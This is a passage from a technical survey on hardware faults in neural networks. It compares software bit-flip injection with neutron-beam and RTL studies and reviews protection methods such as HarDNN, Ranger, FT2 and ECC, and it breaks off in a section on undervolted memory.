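Campaigns usually run many inputs for each fault. Inputs that share a fault tend to fail together, so they should not be counted as separate trials. A single flip may ruin the answer for nearly every image or for none. Ten faults tested on 1,000 images each give 10,000 results but only ten samples of faults. If one of the ten faults ruins every answer and the other nine have no effect, the measured failure rate is 10%, and the next ten random faults could easily give 0% or 20%.

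For F faults with K inputs each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is roughly

B/F + W/(F × K)

where B measures how much the failure rate differs between faults, and W how much the outcomes differ between inputs under the same fault. Adding inputs reduces only the second term. To reduce the first, the researchers have to inject more faults.

For *DEAR-CNN*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025) injected 16,640 faults into each of several classifiers and ran 10,000 images per fault, or 166.4 million classifications per network. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, 2.46% of the classifications were critical. These came from 826 faults, each of which affected about half the images on average. The margin of error at 99% confidence would be 0.003 percentage points if all the classifications were independent. Treating each fault as one sample gives a margin of at least 0.2 points, about 70 times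 as wide.

Counting faults instead of classifications can also reverse a comparison between networks. For LeNet on the same images, only 0.34% of classifications were critical, about a seventh of ResNet-18's share. Yet 1,158 faults were critical for at least one image, 40% more than in ResNet-18. Each of these faults affected about 5% of the images on average. A study that reports a single rate of "critical faults" therefore needs to specify how many images a fault must affect to count as critical.

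The same dependence occurs when a server handles several requests to a language model. Servers often store intermediate results for text that many requests share, such as a system prompt, so that the model doesn't have to process it again. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), most flips in such a shared block changed the outputs of exactly the requests that used it. Many wrong answers can therefore result from a single fault.

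Testing more inputs helps find faults that affect only a few of them. When Bellarmino and colleagues added images in random order, they needed nearly all 10,000 to find every fault that was critical for at least one image. They needed fewer when they started with the images that were hardest for the fault-free network to classify. Using this smaller set saves time when counting critical faults, but it would overstate how often a fault changes the answer for an ordinary image.

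## Software injection compared with particle beams and circuit simulation

A larger sample makes an injection campaign's estimates more precise, but it can't correct a wrong fault model. A particle that hits a working chip may disturb the thread scheduler or a control signal instead of flipping one bit in a weight or an activation. Researchers have compared random bit flips with beam tests and RTL simulation to find out whether the flips predict the effects of such faults.

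### What a beam test and an RTL simulation measure

In a beam test, researchers place a running chip in a beam of neutrons with energies similar to those of natural neutrons in the atmosphere. They count the wrong outputs and crashes and divide by the *fluence*, the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. Multiplying by the natural neutron flux converts the result into a failure rate:

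FIT = (errors / fluence) × natural flux per hour × 10⁹

Suppose a chip produces 100 wrong outputs in 24 hours at 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, a typical flux for these tests. The fluence is about 3 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre. At sea level, about 13 neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour, so the chip's error rate there is 100 / (3 × 10¹¹) × 13 × 10⁹, or about 4.3 FIT (failures per billion hours).

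A neutron beam hits every circuit in its path, so researchers don't have to assume which bits flip. But they see only the output and can't tell which circuit failed. They also learn nothing about permanent defects, because neutrons cause transient faults.

In RTL simulation, researchers choose the register and clock cycle in which a fault occurs, and can then follow the error through every later step. This takes a lot of time and requires the chip's circuit description, which GPU makers don't publish. The simulation also doesn't measure how often such a fault occurs.

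### Neural networks in a neutron beam

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* reports beam tests of two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the Tesla K40 and the newer V100. The K40 ran the object detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN and the image classifier ResNet, and the V100 ran YOLOv3. Each network spent at least 24 hours in the beam. The study counts an SDC as critical if it changes a class or a detected object, and as tolerable otherwise.

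| Network | GPU | Critical share of SDCs, ECC off | Critical share of SDCs, ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | K40 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | K40 | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv3, FP16 | V100 | not tested | 21% |
| YOLOv3, FP32 | V100 | not tested | 27% |

According to the study, ECC removed mainly tolerable errors and failed to reduce the critical ones. However, its figures are not quite consistent. It reports that ECC lowered the SDC rate by 21% for YOLOv1 and by 13.6% for Faster R-CNN. Combined with the shares in the table, this would mean that ECC made critical errors about six times as frequent in YOLOv1 and four times as frequent in Faster R-CNN, which is hard to explain. If ECC instead lowered the SDC rates *to* 21% and 13.6% of their values without ECC, the rate of critical errors would have stayed roughly the same, as the study claims.

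Crashes were more frequent than SDCs in every configuration. These networks often synchronize the GPU with the main processor, and a fault during synchronization can crash the program. ECC raised the crash rate by up to 30% on the K40, because it halts the program when it detects an error it can't correct. *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (2021) found a similar imbalance for YOLOv3 on a GPU of the K40's generation, with a crash rate 5.1 times the SDC rate even with ECC off.

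To see how an error spreads, the researchers also exposed GPUs running only large matrix multiplications, which make up 70% to 86% of the operations in these networks. In most of the wrong results, a single neutron had corrupted several elements of the output matrix. The wrong elements often lay along a row or column or filled a rectangular block. A block probably appears when a fault disrupts the scheduling of the threads that compute one tile of the matrix together. ECC corrects memory faults, which tend to corrupt single elements or lines of elements, so blocks made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

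### Predicted and measured failure rates

Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, tested whether injection results can predict the failure rate that a beam test measures. They first ran small test programs in the beam to obtain a failure rate for each type of circuit. Most of these programs repeated a single instruction, such as addition or multiplication. They then injected single bit flips into 15 programs, including YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. To predict each program's FIT rate, they added up the circuits' contributions much as Li and colleagues did for Eyeriss, but weighted each circuit by how much the program uses it. They included memory in the sum when ECC was off, and adjusted the sum for how busy the program keeps the GPU. The approach resembles that of *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020), which needs beam tests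 only once per GPU generation, plus fast injections for each new program.

Finally, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran the programs themselves under the beam. The table compares the measured rates with the predictions based on NVBitFI. A negative number means the prediction was higher than the measured rate.

| GPU | ECC | SDCs: average ratio of measured to predicted rate | Crashes: average ratio of measured to predicted rate |
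|---|---|---|---|
| K40c | off | 1.8 | 120 |
| K40c | on | 2.7 | 629 |
| V100 | off | −2.2 | 60 |
| V100 | on | 10.2 | 46,700 |

For SDCs, most predictions were within a factor of five of the measured rate. The averages in the table understate the individual errors because positive and negative ratios cancel. On the K40c without ECC, the measured rate for YOLOv2 was 12 times the prediction, while the prediction for YOLOv3 was 7 times the measured rate. These count as ratios of 12 and −7, which average to 2.5.

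The prediction was too low in 25 of 38 cases. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues give two main reasons. The injectors can't reach the scheduler and other hidden circuits, and the beam tests of single instructions covered only the most common types, which account for over 70% of the instructions in the programs. Predictions were usually better with ECC off, because memory faults then dominate and bit flips represent them well.

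The crash predictions failed because most crashes start outside the circuits that the calculation covers and have little to do with wrong numbers in an arithmetic unit. A fault can corrupt the scheduler, the instruction cache or the destination of a jump, or it can interrupt communication with the main processor. ECC itself also halts programs.

Even the SDC predictions depended on beam data for the individual circuits, so they show that injected bit flips can be used to estimate how errors propagate, but not that software injection alone can produce a failure rate.

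### Replaying circuit-level errors in software

RTL simulation can show how faults in the hidden circuits affect a calculation. In *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*, Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021) injected over 1.5 million one-off faults into FlexGripPlus, an open RTL model of an early NVIDIA GPU. They left out memory because they assumed ECC protects it, and recorded how each fault changed the results of 12 common instructions.

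The typical corrupted result had about 24 wrong bits out of 32, yet fewer than 0.05% of the errors changed a value by more than a factor of 100. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues describe the wrong bits as randomly distributed, but both findings can hold for floating-point numbers only if most of the wrong bits are in the mantissa. This agrees with Tung and colleagues' finding that exponent bits were the least likely to change.

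The number of wrong values depended on which circuit had the fault. A fault in an ordinary arithmetic unit corrupted the result of one thread, while a fault in the scheduler corrupted an average of 28 of the 32 threads in a warp. A fault in the *pipeline registers*, which hold data and control signals between processing steps, corrupted an average of 18.

When the simulated GPU multiplied matrices in tiles of 8 by 8 elements, 54.6% of the SDCs from scheduler faults corrupted all or nearly all of the tile. Faults in the pipeline registers most often corrupted a row (45.4%). Beam tests had suggested that the scheduler causes the tile errors, and the simulation let the researchers trace them to it.

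Simulating whole networks this way would take too long. Simulating one fault in a full program would take more than ten hours on the team's 12-processor server, so the 48,000 faults they wanted to study would take over 54 years. Instead, they stored the error patterns in a database and replayed them with a modified NVBitFI on a real GPU, which took 350 hours.

For each fault, the modified tool looks up the instruction, the size of its inputs and the faulty circuit. It then draws a relative error from a *power-law distribution*, in which small errors are common and large ones rare:

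relative error = x_min × (1 − r)^(−1/(α − 1))

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1, and the minimum error x_min and α come from the RTL results. With α = 2, for example, half of all draws are less than 2x_min, and one in ten exceeds 10x_min.

More realistic error sizes made a moderate difference. A single bit flip changed the output of YOLOv3 in 17% of runs, compared with 27% for an error drawn from the RTL data. For LeNet, the figures were 3% and 4%.

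Corrupting a whole tile changed LeNet's output about 12 times as often as either kind of single-value error. The predicted digit changed in 20% of the tile errors and in none of the single-value errors. In YOLOv3, 15% of the tile errors were critical. The number and arrangement of wrong values therefore matter more than which bits change within a single value. Tyagi and colleagues later used error patterns from RTL simulation to study training.

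### Comparing the replayed errors with the beam

The 2022 beam study checked some of these patterns against real hardware. It injected four types of fault into YOLOv3 on the V100: a single bit flip, a random value in one thread, random values in every thread of a warp, and zeros in every thread of a warp. The last two imitate a scheduler fault. The table gives the share of SDCs that were critical. The injection figures are derived from ratios in the study.

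| Source of the errors | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |
| Mix of four fault types | about 24% | about 27% |
| Single bit flips only | about 7% | about 3% |

The mix matches the beam closely. Compared with the mix, single flips understate the critical share by a factor of 3.5 in FP16 and 8.7 in FP32. The match is weaker validation than *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* suggests. The researchers injected 2,000 faults of each type, but nothing indicates that a real GPU produces the four types equally often. To save time, they also injected only into video frames on which the beam had already caused critical errors. These frames may be unusually sensitive, which would raise all the injection figures and make the shortfall for single flips even larger on ordinary frames.

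### FIdelity: from one flip-flop to the wrong outputs

Accelerators built only for neural networks are more regular than GPUs, so engineers can often work out the effect of a fault without simulating the circuit. *FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) does this for *flip-flops*, the one-bit storage cells between processing steps. It identifies which outputs of a layer use the value in a given flip-flop, and defines the flip-flop's *reuse factor* as the maximum number of such outputs.

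The main example is NVDLA, an open accelerator design from NVIDIA with 16 MAC units that work in parallel, each computing a different output map. Each unit keeps one weight for 16 clock cycles and receives a new input in each cycle, so the weight contributes to 16 neighbouring outputs in one map. A flip-flop that holds one bit of this weight therefore has a reuse factor of 16.

Suppose a particle flips the bit just before the sixth cycle. The first five outputs have already used the correct weight, and the other 11 use the wrong one:

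```
clock cycle    1   2   3   4   5   6   7   ...  16
weight         w   w   w   w   w   w*  w*  ...  w*
output         1   2   3   4   5   6*  7*  ...  16*

* wrong value
```

To reproduce the fault in software, FIdelity flips the same bit of the weight, recalculates those 11 outputs and leaves all the others unchanged. The two usual software faults would not reproduce it, because flipping the stored weight would affect the whole output map and flipping a finished activation would affect only one value.

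A bit flip in a flip-flop that holds an input causes a different pattern of errors. The chip sends each input to all 16 MAC units in the same cycle, so the flip corrupts the same position in 16 output maps. The table gives the error patterns for a convolutional layer on NVDLA.

| What the flip-flop holds | Share of flip-flops | Effect of one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Input or weight on its way to the on-chip buffer | 7.3% | every output that uses the value |
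| Input between the buffer and the multiplier | 16.2% | 16 outputs, one in each of 16 maps |
| Weight between the buffer and the multiplier | 21.6% | up to 16 neighbouring outputs in one map |
| Partial sum or finished output | 37.9% | one output |
| Local control signal | 5.7% | one output, with an unpredictable value |
| Global control signal, such as the layer's size | 11.3% | a large share of the outputs, or a hang |

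An injector that flips a bit in one activation thus imitates at most the 37.9% of flip-flops that hold partial sums or outputs.

He and colleagues validated FIdelity with 60,000 RTL injections in layers from five networks. About 10,000 of the faults had an effect. In all 8,262 cases involving data flip-flops, FIdelity predicted the same wrong outputs and values as the RTL simulation. For the 138 faults in local control signals, it identified the affected output but not its value, because it substitutes a random number. It also treats every fault in an active global control signal as a failure, although about 9.5% of them were masked.

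The validation covers a single chip design and, for data faults, checks results only as far as the layer's output. It also assumes that particles cause single flips in flip-flops, which only a beam test could confirm. Within those limits, the agreement is much closer than for GPUs, which have more complicated scheduling and secret designs.

He and colleagues ran 46 million injections in software and found that ordinary single-bit injection understated NVDLA's failure rate by a factor of up to 25. They calculated the reference rate with FIdelity itself, because a full RTL campaign would have taken over 100 million processor hours. Global control signals contributed the largest share of the total failure rate, and ordinary injection can't reach them, so they probably account for much of the gap.

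### Electromagnetic pulses on a commercial accelerator

A more recent hardware experiment also produced failures that flipping an activation can't reproduce. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) aimed single electromagnetic pulses at a small commercial accelerator running three image classifiers. At the most sensitive spots, 18% to 31% of the pulses cut accuracy below 5%. The network stayed in this state for all later images until the researchers reloaded it. Pulses had the same effect when the device was idle with a network loaded. Other pulses made the device hang until the researchers cut its power.

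Software injection could reproduce the lasting collapse by corrupting stored weights, if the pulses did damage the weights, but it could not reproduce the hangs. Kučerák and colleagues caution that pulse tests cannot replace neutron tests, so their percentages are not failure rates for a device in normal use.

### Which questions single-bit injection can answer

A single flipped bit is a realistic fault for a weight stored in memory without ECC. Ruospo and colleagues deliberately keep their injections independent of the hardware, which suits questions about the network itself, such as which bit positions or layers are most sensitive. A flipped exponent bit in a stored weight does the same damage on any chip that uses the same number format and calculates in the same way.

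Single flips can also give a rough ranking of programs by their sensitivity to arithmetic errors. Across the eight programs in the two-level GPU study, single flips and RTL-sized errors produced nearly the same order, with LeNet the least sensitive and YOLOv3 next. When a fault corrupted a whole tile, however, LeNet became more sensitive than YOLOv3, probably because the 64 wrong values make up a larger part of its small layers.

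Software injection is less reliable for comparing number formats. In the 2022 study, 9.3% of injected single-bit flips changed the output of YOLOv3 in FP16 and 2.9% in FP32, so FP16 looked three times as vulnerable. But in the beam, the FP16 version had the lower SDC rate. It uses fewer circuits and less on-chip memory, so neutrons have less to hit, and software injection does not account for this difference.

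Estimating absolute failure rates requires data on how often each circuit fails, and no fixed correction can replace that data. Single-bit injection understated the failure rate for NVDLA by a factor of up to 25, but software injection overstated the harm per fault about fivefold for Tonetto and colleagues' simulated array. Single-bit injection gives hardly any information about crashes and faults in control logic.

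## Finding the sensitive layers and protecting only those

Software injection can show which parts of a network are most sensitive to errors, though it can't give a chip's failure rate. This is useful because protecting the whole network by running every calculation twice and comparing the results doubles the work, although it catches most transient arithmetic errors. Tesla's driving computer has two complete chips for this kind of redundancy, as Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020) note in *HarDNN*. They propose duplicating only the calculations in which faults cause the most silent data corruptions (SDCs).

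### Making a vulnerability profile

A vulnerability profile ranks the layers, channels or operators of a network by their contribution to the total risk. For each part i, researchers multiply two numbers:

Vᵢ = (share of all faults that occur in i) × (probability that a fault in i causes an SDC)

They estimate the second number by fault injection. The first is usually the part's share of the multiplications for faults in arithmetic, or of the stored bits for faults in memory. The table shows an example with invented numbers for a three-layer network.

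| Layer | Share of multiplications | SDC probability per fault | Product | Share of all SDCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.60% | 29% |
| B | 35% | 3% | 1.05% | 51% |
| C | 5% | 8% | 0.40% | 20% |

Layer C is the most sensitive, but it performs so little of the computation that few faults occur there. If protecting each layer takes about the same overhead, engineers should protect layer B first, because it causes half of the SDCs.

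Duplication is different because the extra work it adds grows with the amount of work being duplicated. Duplicating B adds 35% more work and covers 51% of the SDCs, which is about 1.5 points of coverage per point of extra work, compared with 4 for C. The share of multiplications scales coverage and extra work equally, so it cancels out, and ranking by SDC probability alone gives the most coverage per unit of extra work. Mahmoud and colleagues rank by the product of that probability and the share of multiplications, then duplicate from the top, so they could probably have reached the same coverage with somewhat less work.

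### HarDNN: measuring the loss instead of counting wrong answers

HarDNN profiles *feature maps*, the outputs of a convolutional layer's filters. The importance of a single value in a map depends on where the object is in the picture, while the map as a whole responds to the same feature wherever it appears. To protect a map, the chip computes it twice and compares the copies. A mismatch reveals an error but doesn't correct it, so the system still has to respond, for example by repeating the calculation.

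ResNet50, one of the 11 image classifiers in the study, has 26,560 feature maps. Ranking them by counting misclassifications takes many injections because misclassifications are rare. If 1% of the faults in a map change the top class, 256 injections will produce two or three misclassifications on average, too few to distinguish it from a map that is half as vulnerable.

Mahmoud and colleagues therefore measure how much each fault changes the *cross-entropy loss*, −ln(p), where p is the network's confidence in the correct class. For N injections in a map, the score is

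Δloss = (1/N) Σ |loss in the golden run − loss in the faulty run|

If a fault lowers the confidence in "truck" from 0.80 to 0.65, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.43, which adds 0.21 to the sum. A count of misclassifications would not change, because "truck" is still the top class. Summing the changes in loss therefore captures some information from nearly every fault that reaches the output.

For ResNet50, 256 injections per map gave almost the same loss-based profile as 2,048, which took 35.5 hours on one GPU. The profile therefore settles quickly, though this doesn't show that its ranking is right. The evidence for the ranking comes from AlexNet, where the loss-based profile approached one based on misclassifications in 12,288 injections per map. A gradient-based method needed no injections but was far less accurate. It took 2.5 hours for ResNet50, only about two hours less than 256 injections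 per map should take.

In SqueezeNet, duplicating less than 30% of the multiplications covered 90% of the silent data corruptions (SDCs). Coverage grew faster than the extra computation in all the networks, but the advantage was smaller in networks whose feature maps are closer in size. These figures include only arithmetic faults that corrupt a single value. Mahmoud and colleagues assume other hardware protects the memory.

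### Ranger: forcing activations back into their normal range

Duplication requires a second calculation, and a third if the first two disagree. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, which avoids both. Before deployment, Ranger runs the fault-free network on about 20% of the training data and records the smallest and largest output of each activation function. It then adds a step after each of these functions that replaces any value outside the recorded range with the nearest bound.

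Ranger applies the same bounds to pooling, reshaping and concatenation steps that follow an activation function, because their outputs can't normally exceed their inputs. Suppose one ReLU has an upper bound of 10 and the next has 1,000. A fault in the max-pooling step between them changes a 2 to 1,026, and the following convolution passes it on unchanged. If Ranger protected only the two ReLUs, the value would be 1,000 after the second one. With a bound of 10 on the pooling step, Ranger reduces the value to 10 before it reaches the convolution.

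Chen and colleagues injected random bit flips into operator outputs. For the steering networks, the table shows averages over four limits on steering-angle error, from 15 to 120 degrees.

| Networks and faults | SDC rate without Ranger | SDC rate with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers, one flip | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Two of these classifiers, 2–5 flips | 47.55% | 0.87% |
| Comma.ai steering network, one flip | 24.98% | 0.49% |
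| Dave steering network, one flip | 20.42% | 7.35% |

Ranger helped the Dave steering network least. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Dave's final step, which uses an arctangent function to calculate the angle in radians and is sensitive to small errors. They retrained Dave to output degrees, which made Ranger more effective. The average they give for the two steering networks, a reduction from 23.76% to 2.49%, matches the results only when the retrained Dave is used. With the original Dave, the average falls from 22.7% to 3.9%.

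The clipping steps increased the number of arithmetic operations by an average of 0.53%. Measured running time rose 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. None of the networks lost accuracy in fault-free runs, and in VGG16 only 5 of 50,000 cases produced a value outside the bounds.

The main tests used 32-bit fixed-point numbers, which partly explains the high SDC rates without Ranger. Li and colleagues found that a flip in AlexNet was about 19 times as likely to cause an SDC in one 32-bit fixed-point format as in FP32. The tests also left out faults in the last layer, where clipping doesn't help because the values directly determine the answer.

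### What clipping leaves uncorrected

Clipping suits exponent errors because they are large. If a flip changes an activation from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸ and the upper bound is 10, clipping replaces the corrupted value with 10. This is still wrong, but later layers can often tolerate it because they have handled values of this size before. An error that changes 0.5 to 5 is within the bounds, so Ranger leaves it unchanged.

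A tighter bound catches more errors but also clips more correct values. Chen and colleagues lowered the bound for the retrained Dave model from the maximum to the 99.9th percentile of the recorded values. The share of faults that moved the steering angle by more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%. They call the loss of accuracy marginal. The average error rose only from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, but the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, rose by 41%.

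In FP32 classifiers, errors that stay within the normal range rarely cause misclassifications. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues tested three such classifiers in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) and found that when no activation left its normal range, at most about 2 in 10,000 faulty runs ended in a misclassification. Staying within the normal range offers less protection in INT8, because even the worst flip in a stored number gives a value that looks normal. Chen and colleagues expect Ranger to work with 8-bit numbers too, but they didn't test this.

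Ranger was also much less effective against faults in weights, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. A wrong weight can push most of a feature map above the bound, and clipping then fills the map with the maximum value. Hong and colleagues had also found that capping activations left many of VGG16's parameters vulnerable. Geissler and colleagues got better results by setting out-of-range values to 0, which removes the damaged part of the map, much as pruning would. In tests that flipped only sign and exponent bits, this reduced the SDC rate for weight faults more than 50-fold, to about 1% or less.

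Chen and colleagues had rejected this option because it made VGG16 misclassify three of five inputs. If these were the five cases with naturally large values, as seems likely, the option caused three errors in 50,000 cases, few enough to accept in a system whose weights have no other protection.

### FT2: taking the bounds from the first token

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FT2* that Ranger protects language models poorly. Ranger clips only around activation functions, and each block of a language model has one activation function but six or seven *linear layers*, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. In tests on Llama2-7B with flips in exponent bits, Ranger barely lowered the SDC rate. The best of three existing clipping methods left a rate of 1.25%, compared with 0.19% for FT2's own method.

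The other difficulty is profiling the model to record the bounds, which took between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on an A100 GPU and needs suitable data that may not be available. When Sun and colleagues took the bounds from unrelated datasets, between 1.09% and 1.81% of the correct answers became wrong without any fault. They compare this loss with the SDC rate of unprotected models, 0.92% to 3.03%, but the loss is far more serious because badly chosen bounds affect every answer, while the SDC rate applies only to the rare answers during which a fault occurs. The loss figures are puzzling, though, because the test had only 50 questions, so one wrong answer would be 2%.

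FT2 instead records each protected layer's range of values while the model generates the first token, then doubles these bounds and uses them for the remaining tokens. Without the doubling, Qwen2-7B had a higher SDC rate than with no protection, because clipping damaged correct values. During the first token, FT2 can only replace NaNs with 0, but this token takes less than 9% of the running time, so few faults occur then.

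To choose the layers, Sun and colleagues injected faults into all the linear layers while protecting all but one type. In GPT-J-6B, the SDC rate was 0.29% to 0.38% when they left the query, key or first feed-forward layers unprotected, and 0.75% to 1.82% when they left out the value, output or second feed-forward layers. The rates were lower for the first group because the model scales down the results of the query and key layers and sends those of the first feed-forward layer through an activation function, and both steps reduce large errors. FT2 therefore protects a linear layer if neither kind of step comes before the next linear layer. Engineers can apply this rule by reading the model's design, without a new injection campaign.

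Across seven models, three datasets and three types of bit flip, FT2 reduced SDCs by an average of 92.92% and added 3.42% to the running time. It clips out-of-bounds activations to the bound instead of setting them to 0, because language models naturally produce a few very large activations and zeroing those could make a correct answer wrong. All the faults were injected into the outputs of linear layers, so the result doesn't cover faults in weights. FT2 also doesn't correct errors within the bounds, some of which the selective checksums in a later section can detect.

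### ECC and the top exponent bit in vision transformers

For weights in memory, a profile can be as narrow as a single bit position. *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026) studied two small *vision transformers*, image classifiers with an architecture like that of language models. Each has about 5.7 million weights, or 182 million bits in FP32. Without protection, accuracy fell sharply at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁸, or about two flips in the whole network. With a common error-correcting code (ECC), accuracy held until the error rate reached about 10⁻⁵.

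The code fails when two flips hit the same memory line. With 64 data bits and 8 check bits per line, the expected number of such lines in one network is about

2.8 million × 2,556 × p²

where p is the bit error rate and 2,556 is the number of pairs among 72 bits. This gives 0.7 lines at 10⁻⁵, 6.5 at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 73 at 10⁻⁴. Lines of 128 bits need less extra memory, 7% instead of 12.5%, but almost twice as many of them would contain two flips.

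Since nearly all the damage came from the top exponent bit, Ahmadilivani and colleagues store two more copies of it in the lowest two mantissa bits, which have no measurable effect on accuracy. Before the network runs, software takes a majority vote among the three copies. The method needs no extra memory. It kept the networks usable at an error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, where ECC alone did worse, and it worked up to 10⁻⁴ when combined with ECC.

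ECC works better than this comparison suggests. On a data-centre GPU, a double flip would stop the program rather than let it run with wrong weights. The error rates in the comparison are also extreme. At the particle-strike rate that Li and colleagues assumed for on-chip memory, a network of this size would suffer one flip in about 32 years. The method is therefore most useful for memory that has no ECC or constantly produces errors.

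### Using a profile on other inputs, formats and faults

A ranking of feature maps carries over well to new images of the same kind. Mahmoud and colleagues made profiles from 80% of their correctly classified images, and the predicted coverage closely matched the coverage on the other 20%. Activation bounds are more sensitive to a change of data, as the language model test with unrelated datasets shows. Geissler and colleagues found upper bounds of up to 45 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but no higher than 19 after retraining for traffic-camera images.

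Mahmoud and colleagues also report that the ranking hardly changes between floating-point and INT8 networks or between random values and bit flips. But their random floating-point values never exceeded the largest value normally seen in the map, and INT8 flips can't produce values far beyond that range either. The comparison therefore doesn't cover the huge values that exponent flips produce.

Narrow fixed-point weights have no exponent bit that dominates the rest, so a bit-level profile from FP32 is of little use for them. Weng and colleagues instead rank the bits of these weights by position and by the second derivatives of the loss, which indicate how sensitive the network is to a change in each weight. One of their test cases is a chip with about 2,000 six-bit weights for a particle detector at CERN. Its designers store every weight three times, and the ranking could show which weights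 need this protection most.

Which bits need protection also depends on whether faults occur in weights or activations. In Geissler and colleagues' FP32 tests, the top exponent bit accounted for over 99% of the SDCs from weight faults in all three classifiers. For activation faults, its share was 96% in ResNet-50, but only 40% in VGG-16 and 25% in AlexNet, where activations are often larger than 2 and flips in other exponent bits can enlarge them. Tripling the top exponent bit would therefore protect AlexNet's weights but miss about three-quarters of the SDCs that start in its activations.

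## Running chips at low voltage and accepting bit errors

Some engineers deliberately run memory at a voltage so low that it constantly produces errors, because lowering the voltage saves energy. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a 20% lower voltage saves 36% of this energy (1 − 0.8²). Running a chip below its specified voltage is called *undervolting*. Manufacturers build in a safety margin, so small reductions cause no errors, but beyond that margin, the bit error rate in memory rises exponentially as the voltage falls.

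At a bit error rate of 1%, the probability that an 8-bit weight contains at least one wrong bit is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. In a network with 5.5 million such weights, about 425,000 would be wrong. Error-correcting codes (ECC) help little at this rate, because 13.5% of 64-bit words would contain two or more wrong bits, and the most common code can correct only one per word.

Two years before *Ares*, *Minerva* (Reagen, Whatmough and colleagues, 2016) presented an accelerator design that lowers the memory voltage and handles the resulting errors. Extra circuits detect faulty reads, and the chip masks the affected bits or words. According to the survey *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (2022), this lets the design tolerate a fault probability above 10⁻³. Reagen and colleagues report that the lower memory voltage cut power by a factor of 2.7. Combined with narrower number formats and skipping small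 activations, it cut power by a factor of 8.1 with no loss of accuracy.

### What low-voltage memory errors look like

In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) trained the network to tolerate bit errors without using detection circuits. They started from measurements of 32 arrays of SRAM, the fast on-chip memory. At the voltage that produced 1% bit errors, each memory access used about 30% less energy than at the lowest error-free voltage.

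Manufacturing is imprecise, so memory cells differ slightly and each fails at its own voltage. A cell that fails at one voltage will usually fail at lower ones too. These faults are therefore intermittent, and they stay in the same places as long as the voltage doesn't change. The pattern differs between arrays and between chips. Of the two chips that Stutz and colleagues show, one had failing cells scattered at random, while the other had failing cells that lined up in columns and mostly turned 0s into 1s.

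The study uses a simpler fault model in which every stored bit flips with the same probability p, independently of the others. To imitate a falling voltage, the software assigns each bit a random number between 0 and 1 and flips the bit if its number is at most p. Raising p then keeps the existing flips and adds new ones. The main test network has 5.5 million weights and classifies CIFAR10 images, and each accuracy figure is an average over 50 random error patterns.

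### Quantization, clipping and training with errors

The method of converting weights to integers had a large effect on robustness, even where it hardly affected accuracy without errors. At an error rate of 0.05%, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 14.0% with one 8-bit scale for the whole network, but was still 94.5% with a separate scale for each layer. Flipping the top bit changes a weight by about half the range that the scale covers. If the largest weight in the network is 1 but one layer has no weight above 0.1, a flip under a shared scale can cause an error ten times as large as any correct weight in that layer.

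Stutz and colleagues also allowed a range that need not be symmetric around zero, switched to unsigned integers, and rounded to the nearest integer instead of dropping the fraction. At an error rate of 0.5%, these three changes raised accuracy from 75.2% to 88.7%. The asymmetric range alone lowered it to 59.2%, and adding unsigned integers raised it to 83.0%. Stutz and colleagues attribute the drop to the sign bit, which no longer matches the sign of the weight when the range is asymmetric. This can't be the whole reason, since flipping the top bit changes the stored number by 128 whether the integer is signed or unsigned.

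Rounding mattered most with 4-bit weights. At an error rate of 0.05%, a 4-bit network without rounding performed at chance level, while one with rounding was 94.3% accurate. Stutz and colleagues suggest that a network can learn during training to compensate for imprecise conversion. Bit flips presumably upset that compensation.

*Weight clipping* keeps every weight within a narrow range during training, such as −0.1 to 0.1. Training rewards high confidence, which requires large differences between the class scores. A clipped network can't produce these differences with a few large weights, so it has to use many small ones, and each wrong weight matters less. Clipping also makes the errors smaller, but this doesn't explain the benefit, because the correct weights shrink as well.

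To test this explanation, Stutz and colleagues trained networks toward a confidence of only 90%, which reduces the pressure to use many weights. With weights limited to ±0.15, this lowered accuracy at 1% bit errors from 86.9% to 70.6%, as they had predicted. With a limit of ±0.05, accuracy hardly changed (92.8% and 92.7%), so tight clipping seems to make the network use many weights even without that pressure.

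The last method is to inject random errors during training. Each training step works like this:

```
clip the weights to the allowed range
convert them to integers
g1 = gradient with the correct integers
flip each bit with probability p           # new pattern in every step
g2 = gradient with the corrupted integers
update the original weights with g1 + g2
```

The program keeps the original weights in floating point and never corrupts them. Errors injected from the beginning can prevent the network from learning, so injection starts only after the training loss has fallen below a set value.

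The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10. All five networks use the improved quantization. Clipping is to ±0.1, and the networks trained with errors also use clipping.

| Network | No errors | 0.5% bit errors | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, quantization only | 95.7% | 88.7% | 68.0% | 31.4% |
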